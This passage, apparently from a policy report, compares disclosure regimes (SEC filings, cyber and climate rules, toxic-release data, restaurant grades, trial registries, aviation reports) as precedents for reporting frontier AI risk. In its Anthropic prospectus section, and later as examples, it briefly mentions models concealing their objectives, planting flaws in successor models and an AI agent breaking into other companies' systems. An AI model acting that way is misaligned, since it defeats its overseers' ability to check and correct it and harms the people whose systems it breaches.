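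Strauss and colleagues also want to stop large companies from staying private. Before 2012, a company with 500 shareholders generally had to register with the SEC. The JOBS Act raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who lack the wealth or income to count as "accredited" investors. It also excluded employees who receive shares as pay from the count. A vehicle that pools money from many investors counts as a single shareholder. The proposal would instead count the people behind each vehicle, and would require registration once a company had raised, for instance, $1 billion privately.

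Anthropic has since gone public by choice, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. OpenAI paused its own plans in September, according to *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI does tell its private investors about risks. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business* describes a document that covers the company's dependence on Microsoft, its chip supply and its lawsuits. The public knows about the document because the broadcaster CNBC saw it.

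The proposal has a more serious limit for catastrophic risk. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), the two lead researchers, Strauss and O'Reilly, write that the story of a runaway superintelligence does not belong in corporate filings. They see AI as a commercial technology whose risks come from competition for profit, and they prefer to judge it by its effects on business rather than its abilities. Their list of reportable incidents does include important changes to safeguards. But a developer that discovered a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, with no effect yet on customers or revenue, might have nothing to report under the new 8-K item, even though a government worried about catastrophe would want to know about it early.

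### What Anthropic told its investors

A year later, Anthropic included the superintelligence story in a filing anyway. The risk section takes up more than a quarter of its prospectus, compared with about 15% for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, shows that the section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

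Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the company's more specific admissions. Anthropic says Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant flaws in its successors. It also says that models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure, and that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

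Other passages concern the limits of Anthropic's judgement. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company cannot guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that it may discover some abilities only after release. Anthropic also describes real events, including a September 2025 hacking campaign in which it says a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets. The Google+ case gave its lawyers good reason to insist on such examples.

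The filing matters partly because officers and directors sign it. Before it was published, the news site The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with little consequence, and that a signed prospectus would change that. This is true of factual claims, such as how much code Claude writes, but less true of warnings that something "could" happen, which are almost impossible to prove false.

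The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The complaint has some merit, because two of Anthropic's senior staff have spoken more bluntly than the company does in the prospectus. Nolan notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and The State of AI quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science as saying that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic tells investors that its public remarks about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

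Securities law therefore seems to encourage companies to mention every risk and discourage them from saying how likely any of them is. Grossman feared that broad disclosure duties would make the important facts hard to find, and a risk section that takes nearly five hours to read is a fair example. Still, journalists found the striking passages within a day, and those passages reached far more people than most system cards do.

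There is no sign that Anthropic's warnings made it hard to raise money. The company sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Buyers did not necessarily ignore the warnings, since the company had been giving similar ones for years and the price may already have reflected them.

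Anthropic's ordinary shareholders also cannot use their votes to demand more caution, because the founders hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The same arrangement protects the company from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, whatever the business pressure. Investors would struggle to sue over such a general promise.

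### Losses that shareholders do not bear

Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offering price, has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage to other people. The expected harm is $100 billion. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $15 billion. If the accident would do $100 trillion of damage, the expected harm rises to $1 trillion, but the shareholders' expected loss is still at most $15 billion.

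Either accident could wipe out the company, so an investor would consider both material. The materiality test therefore brings some catastrophic risks into a prospectus. But it gives investors little reason to ask which of the two accidents the company faces, or to pay for precautions that make the larger one less bad. In the extreme case of human extinction, thezvi remarks, a company's shares and bonds would perform identically, so the danger gives an investor no reason to prefer one to the other.

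Some investors have reason to care about the harm a company does to others. Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that large funds own shares across the whole economy, so this harm reduces the value of their other holdings. Such funds might press an AI developer for better information, but they would still measure harm by financial losses rather than deaths.

A break-in by an AI agent that costs a trillion-dollar company $20 million may not be material to its investors, but it could be the best available warning of a much worse break-in. The richer the developer, the larger the financial loss may have to be before it alone makes an incident material.

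In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers how AI could harm shareholders but not how it could harm everyone else. He suggests that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti finds that the company describes its efforts more than its results.

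He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam, and found that it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. His examples of what is missing include people whom a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged and doctors in Poland whose skills declined. These harms are real, but they are not catastrophes and most did not involve Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of whether the company has hidden a catastrophic risk. His stronger argument is that the law requires the company to consider the wrong group of people.

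Changing that group would also mean finding someone else to enforce the duty. Shareholders sue over false securities filings because these cost them money, and the fall in the share price shows their loss. A member of the public who reads a misleading account of a dangerous model has usually lost nothing yet. She could sue only after an accident had harmed her, so a duty to inform the public needs a regulator that can act earlier.

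## Cyberattacks and climate risk: US guidance followed by binding rules

The SEC has twice issued guidance on how existing law applied to a new kind of risk and, years later, adopted a binding rule. It issued guidance on cyberattacks in 2011 and 2018 and adopted a rule in 2023, which is still in force. It issued guidance on climate change in 2010 and adopted a rule in March 2024, which has never taken effect. These are the closest precedents for the choice between guidance and a mandate for AI, because the same regulator tried both on the same subject.

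### The cyber guidance of 2011 and 2018

In 2011, no SEC disclosure requirement mentioned cyberattacks. SEC staff explained in *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2011) that companies might have to disclose them anyway, because the law already required companies to describe their most significant risks, their important lawsuits and any event likely to have a material effect on their results. A cyberattack could fall under any of these. Staff told companies to consider how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do, taking into account the attacks they had already suffered.

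Staff advised that if malware had seriously compromised a company's customer data, for example, warning investors that such an attack might happen was probably not enough. A federal appeals court used much the same reasoning against Google's parent company ten years later. Staff also told companies to avoid "boilerplate" that could apply to any business, but said they did not have to publish details that would help attackers.

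The guidance created no new duty. SEC staff stated that it was "not a rule, regulation, or statement" of the Commission, and that the commissioners had neither approved nor disapproved it. It mattered because the SEC could still prosecute misleading filings under the older law the staff were interpreting.

In February 2018, the commissioners issued their own guidance, which repeated and expanded the staff's advice. They also told companies to consider restricting trading by insiders between the discovery of an attack and its announcement. When Google chose not to disclose the Google+ bug a month later, it could argue that there had been no attack to report.

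### What companies disclosed under the guidance

In late 2014, Yahoo's security staff learned that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts. For almost two years, the company told investors only that it faced a risk of breaches. It announced the theft in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. The SEC fined Yahoo's successor company $35 million in 2018. The SEC could therefore enforce the existing law, but it did so more than three years after investors should have been told.

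When the SEC (2023) adopted its rule, it said staff had found that companies mostly reported material attacks in their annual reports, which could be many months after the event. Companies varied in how specifically they described an attack's cause, scope and effects, and some put their warnings about cyber risk among unrelated material, where investors would struggle to find them. The SEC concluded that companies were still disclosing too little despite the guidance.

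The evidence that disclosures were inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that companies were hiding attacks. Readers can find inconsistencies by comparing filings, but nobody has a complete list of undisclosed attacks, let alone of the material ones. Even the SEC, while defending a rule it wanted to adopt, wrote only that companies "may be underreporting".

Companies' disclosures about AI have been similarly generic. Strauss and colleagues cite an Arize AI analysis that found 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their 2024 annual reports. They also cite academic research that found the wording mostly superficial, and letters in which SEC staff repeatedly asked companies for more detail. A general duty to disclose material risks seems to get companies to mention a new risk fairly quickly, but not to say much about it.

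### The 2023 rule on cyberattacks

The commissioners adopted the rule on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). Under the new Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its likely effect on the company. Annual reports must also explain how the company manages cyber risk and how its board oversees that work. Most companies had to start reporting incidents on 18 December 2023, and smaller ones followed in 2024.

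The four days start when the company decides that the attack is material, not when it discovers the attack. Suppose a company discovers a break-in on a Monday, takes three weeks to establish what the intruders took, and then decides that the loss is material. It can lawfully report the break-in on the Friday of that week, 25 days after discovering it. To stop companies from putting off the decision, the SEC required them to make it "without unreasonable delay".

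More than 150 people and organisations commented on the draft. Critics warned that a public report could tip off the attackers or attract new ones, and that companies would stop sharing information about threats with each other. In response, the SEC removed requirements to say whether an attack was ongoing, whether the attackers had taken data and whether the company had fixed the problem. It also dropped a plan to make companies consider whether several minor incidents were material when added together.

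The SEC did not let companies delay disclosure until they had contained an attack. It reasoned that a report on the attack's effects would give hackers little to exploit and that investors needed the information promptly. Only the Attorney General can authorise a delay, by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days at first and another 30 if the danger continues. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* describes a final extension of up to 60 days in extraordinary circumstances.

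AI developers raise the same objection to publishing details of their safeguards, and the SEC's compromise would partly address it. A developer could quickly report an incident and how serious it was, while leaving out the technical details. But a report modeled on the SEC's would cover the incident's effect on the company and omit its effect on everyone else.

The rule also covers only incidents that the reporting company "experiences". If a developer's AI agent broke into another company's computers, the victim, but not the developer, might have to report it under Item 1.05. The developer would have to disclose the break-in only if another requirement applied, such as the duty to describe material risks accurately.

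In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies in important sectors to report serious attacks to a federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These reports are confidential, so they can help the government respond to an attack without alerting the attackers. Critics of the SEC's rule complained that it would make companies publish what Congress had meant to keep private. The SEC replied that confidential reports would not give investors the information they needed.

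Both positions are reasonable because the two kinds of report serve different purposes. But the 2022 law depends on a detailed regulation that the agency has not finished. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the regulation was under White House review on 1 October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027.

### Early reports, and the campaign for repeal

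Some companies reacted to the rule by reporting too much. In January 2024, Microsoft used Item 1.05 to announce that hackers had read the email of some of its senior leaders. It had found no material effect on its operations and had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to affect its finances. Other companies filed similar reports. This was probably prudent, because the SEC could penalise a late report but was unlikely to penalise an unnecessary one.

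Item 1.05 became less useful because investors could no longer assume that an attack reported there was serious. The binding rule still needed guidance to work, so in May 2024 the head of the SEC's corporation finance division asked companies to use Item 8.01, which covers voluntary disclosures, for attacks that were immaterial or that they had not yet assessed.

Strauss and colleagues believe that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". They think companies now disclose attacks faster and more comparably, and that they adapted easily because the earlier guidance had prepared them. This is plausible, but it is the judgement of people who want a similar rule for AI. A good test would take attacks that later became public through other sources and compare how many of them companies had reported before and after December 2023.

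Banking groups, by contrast, want the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance*, filed in May 2025, they argue that the item forces companies to disclose attacks too early and gives investors little useful information. According to freewritings.law, they argue that companies would still disclose material attacks under the general requirements, the SEC's guidance and Item 8.01. The SEC found roughly that system inadequate in 2023. If the SEC keeps the item, the groups want it to cover only attacks that cause "actual harm" and material disruption. A similar limit in an AI law would exclude near misses.

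According to the ICBA (2026), which represents community banks, the groups repeated their request in April 2026 and added that the SEC should not single out cyber risk. The rule remained in force in late November, but it may not last. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of disclosure requirements under SEC chair Paul Atkins, who wants financial materiality to be the only standard. Item 1.05 fits that standard fairly well because it applies only to material attacks. The annual requirement to describe cyber risk management looks more likely to be cut.

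The SEC has also proposed letting companies report to investors twice a year instead of quarterly. If it adopts that change, investors will depend more on Form 8-K to learn about an attack between regular reports.

### Climate: a rule that never took effect

The 2010 climate guidance worked much like the cyber guidance. The Commission explained that a company might have to tell investors about, for example, a new emissions law or a factory at risk of flooding if the effect on the business was material.

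The March 2024 rule required much more. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026) quotes a description of it as "highly specific and granular disclosure from virtually all public companies" on subjects such as greenhouse gas emissions, climate risk management and the financial effects of severe weather. Opponents sued in several parts of the country, and the cases ended up before the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. GRC Report's *Eighth Circuit Keeps SEC Climate Disclosure Rule on Hold Until Agency Acts* reports that 25 states were among the opponents, while 18 states and the District of Columbia joined the case to support the rule.

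The SEC suspended its rule in April 2024 while the court considered it. After a change of president, the SEC's new leaders voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule. They did not repeal it, even though most commissioners thought the SEC had lacked the legal authority to adopt it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Instead, in July 2025, they asked the court to decide the case without them.

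The court refused. In September 2025, it paused the case and told the SEC that "it is the agency's responsibility" to repeal, change or defend its rule, as Mayer Brown's *SEC Moves to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports. Repealing a rule requires the same public notice and comment as adopting one, and the SEC did not formally propose the repeal until 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports that more than 19,000 comments followed, most form letters, and that the SEC was still reading them on 31 August. By late November, the SEC had not announced a final repeal.

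The rule has therefore existed for more than two and a half years without any company having to obey it. The 2010 guidance still applies, and Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that companies must still disclose climate risks that are material to their business. If the SEC completes the repeal, the court could dismiss the case as moot, according to DLA Piper's *SEC published a proposal to formally rescind its landmark 2024 climate-related disclosure* (2026). The court would then not decide whether the SEC had the authority to adopt the rule, and a future Commission could try again.

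The cyber rule probably lasted longer because a cyberattack harms the company that reports it, so its shareholders have a clear interest in knowing about it. Most of the harm from a company's emissions falls on other people, which made it easier for opponents of the climate rule to argue that the SEC was using investor protection to pursue environmental policy. A rule on catastrophic AI risk would be open to the same argument if the SEC adopted it without new authority from Congress.

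### California's climate laws in court

California passed its own climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions, and SB 261 requires companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change. On 9 November 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked parts of these laws under the First Amendment (Simpson Thacher, 2026).

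The court allowed the state to require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, because it treated these disclosures as commercial speech. It blocked all of SB 261 and the requirement to report emissions from the rest of a company's supply chain and from the use of its products. The court held that the blocked requirements compel noncommercial speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly.

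The decision is preliminary and concerns a different subject, but it is another sign that AI laws requiring test results or lists of incidents would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than laws requiring opinions about danger.

### Guidance needs an existing duty

The SEC's experience shows why guidance appeals to regulators. The 2011 staff guidance on cybersecurity needed no vote by the commissioners, and companies had little reason to challenge it because it only explained duties they already had. Guidance also proved hard to undo, as the SEC's climate guidance has lasted longer than the agency's attempt to go beyond it with binding rules.

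Guidance leaves the company to judge what to report, and a company with bad news has an incentive to judge in its own favour. Under the cyber rule, the company still decides whether an attack is material, but the rule set a deadline and a standard place for the report, which makes a failure to report easier to notice and punish. For AI incidents, the company's judgement may be a bigger problem than when or where it reports, because a developer would be deciding how much its own accident matters to other people.

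Guidance also cannot go beyond the law it interprets. The SEC could issue guidance now on how listed AI developers should describe the dangers of their models to investors, and this would bring some benefit with little burden. But the guidance would not cover private companies such as OpenAI, or dangers that are not material to investors.

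## Toxic releases, restaurant grades, clinical trials and aviation reports

Some disclosure rules concern physical danger to the public rather than the financial losses that securities law addresses. Researchers have measured what several of them achieved. The results depend heavily on who produces the information and what happens to people who withhold it.

### Factories and toxic chemicals

In December 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The next summer, a smaller leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturing plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they released into the air, water and ground, and how much they sent elsewhere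 for disposal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. The law does not limit the releases.

The EPA published the first national figures on toxic releases in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied whether these figures were news to journalists and investors. Journalists were more likely to write about a company if its figures were high. Shares in the companies that reported releases fell relative to the market, with an average loss of $4.1 million per company on the first day.

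That was a small loss for a large manufacturer, and investors may have been worried about lawsuits or stricter regulation rather than about the neighbours. But managers seem to have noticed. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their releases by more than others in their industries. In 1988, before the emissions data were published, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years.

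The EPA claims that reported releases fell by about 43% in the first eleven years. It is hard to say how much of this the inventory caused, partly because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and told the EPA to control 189 toxic air pollutants, so many plants would have had to cut their releases anyway. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, pointed out that the existing research consisted mainly of share-price studies, which do not show what individual plants did. Some plants also dropped below the reporting threshold, so their remaining releases were no longer counted. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this might explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

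Some of the reports were also wrong. The law lets plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the measured concentrations did not always fall. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, but invented or careless figures often do not follow this pattern. The reported numbers for lead and nitric acid did not follow it, which suggests that plants were not estimating those emissions accurately.

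Early research found little sign that households reacted to the inventory. The EPA later extended it to more heavily polluting industries, whose figures became public in 2000, as Moulton, Sanders and Wentland describe. Sanders found that these additional figures caused households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. People living near a power plant already knew that it polluted the air, but not how much.

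Journalists can also use quantities to rank plants, because a pound of benzene means the same thing in every report. Frontier AI has no such unit. Two developers may both report that a model falls below their threshold for helping to make biological weapons, but each developer wrote its own threshold and chose its own tests. An equivalent of the EPA's air monitors would also be difficult to build, because outside testers need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, while anyone can sample the air outside a factory.

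### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display the results of their hygiene inspections. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card for its window, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. A restaurant that scored below 70 received a card showing its numerical score.

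Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make restaurants display their grade cards. Many made display compulsory during 1998, but at different times, and until then their restaurants could choose. Because inspectors issued the same cards everywhere, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) could compare compulsory and optional disclosure of the same information, which is rarely possible. The study combined inspection records with tax data on individual restaurants' revenue and with hospital admissions from across California.

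Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue, presumably because customers could not see the score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by about 0.7% at those with a B and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The table shows Jin and Leslie's estimates, compared with the period before the cards.

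| | Compulsory display | Optional display |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection scores | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Revenue of restaurants with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness (disputed) | −20% | −13% |

Optional display achieved more than half of each effect, but Jin and Leslie warned against treating this as support for the unravelling argument. Restaurants in cities that had not yet acted may have expected display to become compulsory soon and prepared for it. Jin and Leslie also suggested that the effect on revenue was weaker because news coverage had emphasised that display was compulsory, so customers who saw no card may have assumed that the inspector had not come yet. A restaurant could then hide a B and pass for one that had not been graded, as Ronald Dye's argument about silence predicts.

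However, only displaying the grade card was voluntary. The county still inspected every restaurant, chose the inspectors and designed the card. An AI developer that discloses voluntarily usually controls both the testing and the publication, so the small gap between the two columns is weak evidence of how well voluntary disclosure would work for AI. If anything, it suggests that independent testing matters more than a duty to publish the results.

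The study became famous for finding that, in 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County but rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since the study came out. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

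Ho and colleagues had set out to build on that result with a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and the surrounding county. While designing it, they realised that hospital admissions for food-borne illness vary too much for such a trial to reliably detect even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles seemed different, they collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, whereas the original study had covered 1995 to 1999. They also collected the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must by law send to health departments.

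One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Much of it apparently came from a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and were already falling when the first grade cards went up. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

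Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other counties of Southern California as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, so the estimated effect should have been zero if the method isolated the effect of grading. Instead, it was about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible, because the other counties cover a huge area and the apparent effect was just as large there from the first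 quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's own figures, restaurants in Los Angeles itself were still without a card for about 85% of that quarter, so the outbreak is a much better explanation for the apparent effect.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. But a score becomes less reliable once a restaurant's income depends on it. After the cards were introduced, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought that inspectors were probably overlooking a violation to spare them a B. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho reported grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. An evaluator who knows that one more failed test would delay an AI model's release faces a similar temptation, even if the developer does not pay her.

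The way information is presented also affects how people respond to it. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores on the site, where people choose restaurants. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive another.

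### Clinical trials

A drug company that publishes only its successful trials can mislead doctors without writing anything false. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed trials in which its antidepressant Paxil did not help children and may have increased suicidal thoughts. A public register lists trials before anyone knows the results, so outsiders can notice when results don't appear. The main US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Federal law required companies to register some trials of treatments for serious diseases, but registering most other trials was voluntary, and many were missing.

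Medical journals changed this before Congress did. In September 2004, a committee of editors from leading journals announced that they would not publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005, and researchers had until September 2005 to register trials already under way. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted 13,153 registered trials in May and 22,714 in October.

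The journal editors had no legal authority, but they controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted. Soft law can change behaviour quickly when a private body can withhold publication, insurance or a large contract. Nobody has comparable leverage over a frontier AI developer's system card, because a developer can release a model without any journal's approval.

Registration may also have reduced selective reporting of results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine may have contributed, but researchers could no longer measure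 many outcomes and then present the best one as the main outcome. An AI developer that announced its safety tests before running them would likewise give up the freedom to choose which tests to emphasize after seeing the results.

The journals' rule covered only registration, so a company could register a trial and never publish its results. In 2007, Congress required the sponsors of many trials to post results on the register within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed regulation took effect in 2017. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day of delay, or over $3.6 million for a year.

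DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, identified 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and either on time or late for 63.8%. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. The US government did worst as a sponsor, posting results on time for 31.4% of its trials.

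Concealment does not explain all of the poor compliance. Companies, which have the most money at stake, were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Sponsors with many registered trials also reported on time far more often than those with few, which suggests that some sponsors lacked the staff or experience to comply. DeVito and colleagues found no sign that the FDA had enforced the deadline, and they thought the lack of enforcement probably explained the poor compliance.

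The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. In 2022, the health department's inspector general published an audit of 72 trials that the National Institutes of Health had run or funded and whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had posted results on time for 35, late for 12 and not at all for 25.

The law may still have improved reporting. A 2015 study found that sponsors had reported only 13% of trials within a year, although it counted some trials that the law did not cover, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The register also makes it possible to count unreported trials. DeVito and colleagues run a public website that tracks each sponsor's overdue trials, and a regulator could use the same data to decide whom to fine. If AI developers had to register their planned safety tests, outsiders could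 keep a similar list of missing results.

### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when to descend. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up a reporting programme.

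Pilots had a reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The FAA pays for much of the work, but NASA does not let its analysts hold jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

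The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system protects the people who file. Each report has a strip with the sender's name and contact details, which NASA can use to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that might identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except for reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached confidentiality.

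The FAA may still learn about a mistake in another way, for example from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his licence if he sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of when he should have become aware of it. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get it. NASA has received over 1.5 million reports, according to the pilot-training site Boldmethod.

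A law that required pilots to publish their mistakes would probably produce fewer reports. If a crew misreads an instruction and corrects the error before anything happens, they may be the only people who know. The FAA could not then punish them for failing to report it, and the public could not draw any conclusion from their silence. Publishing the error would embarrass them and invite a penalty.

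The confidential system also has drawbacks. NASA (2017) describes it as a way to learn and to detect "weak" signals of danger, not as a tool for accountability or whistleblowing. Filing is voluntary, so the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs. A rise may only mean that more pilots have heard of the waiver. NASA publishes its findings without names, so passengers cannot use them to pick a safer airline.

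The system also depends on compulsory rules. Anyone who files with NASA must still make the reports that other regulations require, and the waiver is valuable only because the FAA can punish pilots who do not have it. Immunity for reporting incidents would likewise offer AI developers very little if those incidents carried no penalty.

The aviation waiver protects individuals, and the closest parallel in AI is probably an engineer who accidentally gives a model too much access and notices before it does any harm. She may be the only person who knows, and a confidential channel gives her a reason to report it. If a model breaks into someone's system, however, the developer's logs may record it and the victim may discover it. A regulator with access to those logs could check whether the developer had reported the break-in, so mandatory reporting would be more practical for serious incidents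 than for near misses.

### When public disclosure works

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil compared disclosure policies in many fields and argued that a policy works when the information becomes part of people's ordinary decisions. People must find the information useful enough to change what they do, and companies must then notice the change and respond by reducing the danger. This can fail at any step, for example if customers have no alternative supplier or managers do not know why sales fell. Fung, Graham and Weil therefore favour accurate, comparable figures that people see when making a choice, backed by penalties for non-disclosure and organised groups that will use the information.

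They treated restaurant grades as the model policy and, according to Ho and colleagues, relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence. The finding that grades reduced illness did not hold up, which makes grades a less impressive example, but customers did respond to them and restaurants did get higher scores.

Disclosure of catastrophic AI risk could not rely on customers to put pressure on developers, because most of the people in danger are not customers. The Toxics Release Inventory had the same problem. Few people who lived near a chemical plant bought anything from it, but newspapers and the stock market brought the figures to managers' attention. A disclosure law for AI would need similar intermediaries.

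In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argued that people encounter far more disclosures than they can read, and often lack the knowledge to use the ones they do read. Lawmakers keep adding more because requiring a disclosure costs the government little and offends almost nobody. Ben-Shahar and Schneider once accepted restaurant grading as an exception, but by 2014 they doubted its "sensational" effect on illness.

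Their argument is strongest for documents such as loan agreements and privacy notices, which ordinary people have to use to make a complicated decision alone. It is weaker for system cards, which can work if a few hundred specialists read them carefully. But their explanation of why lawmakers like disclosure also applies to AI and makes the warnings about "transparency washing" more credible.

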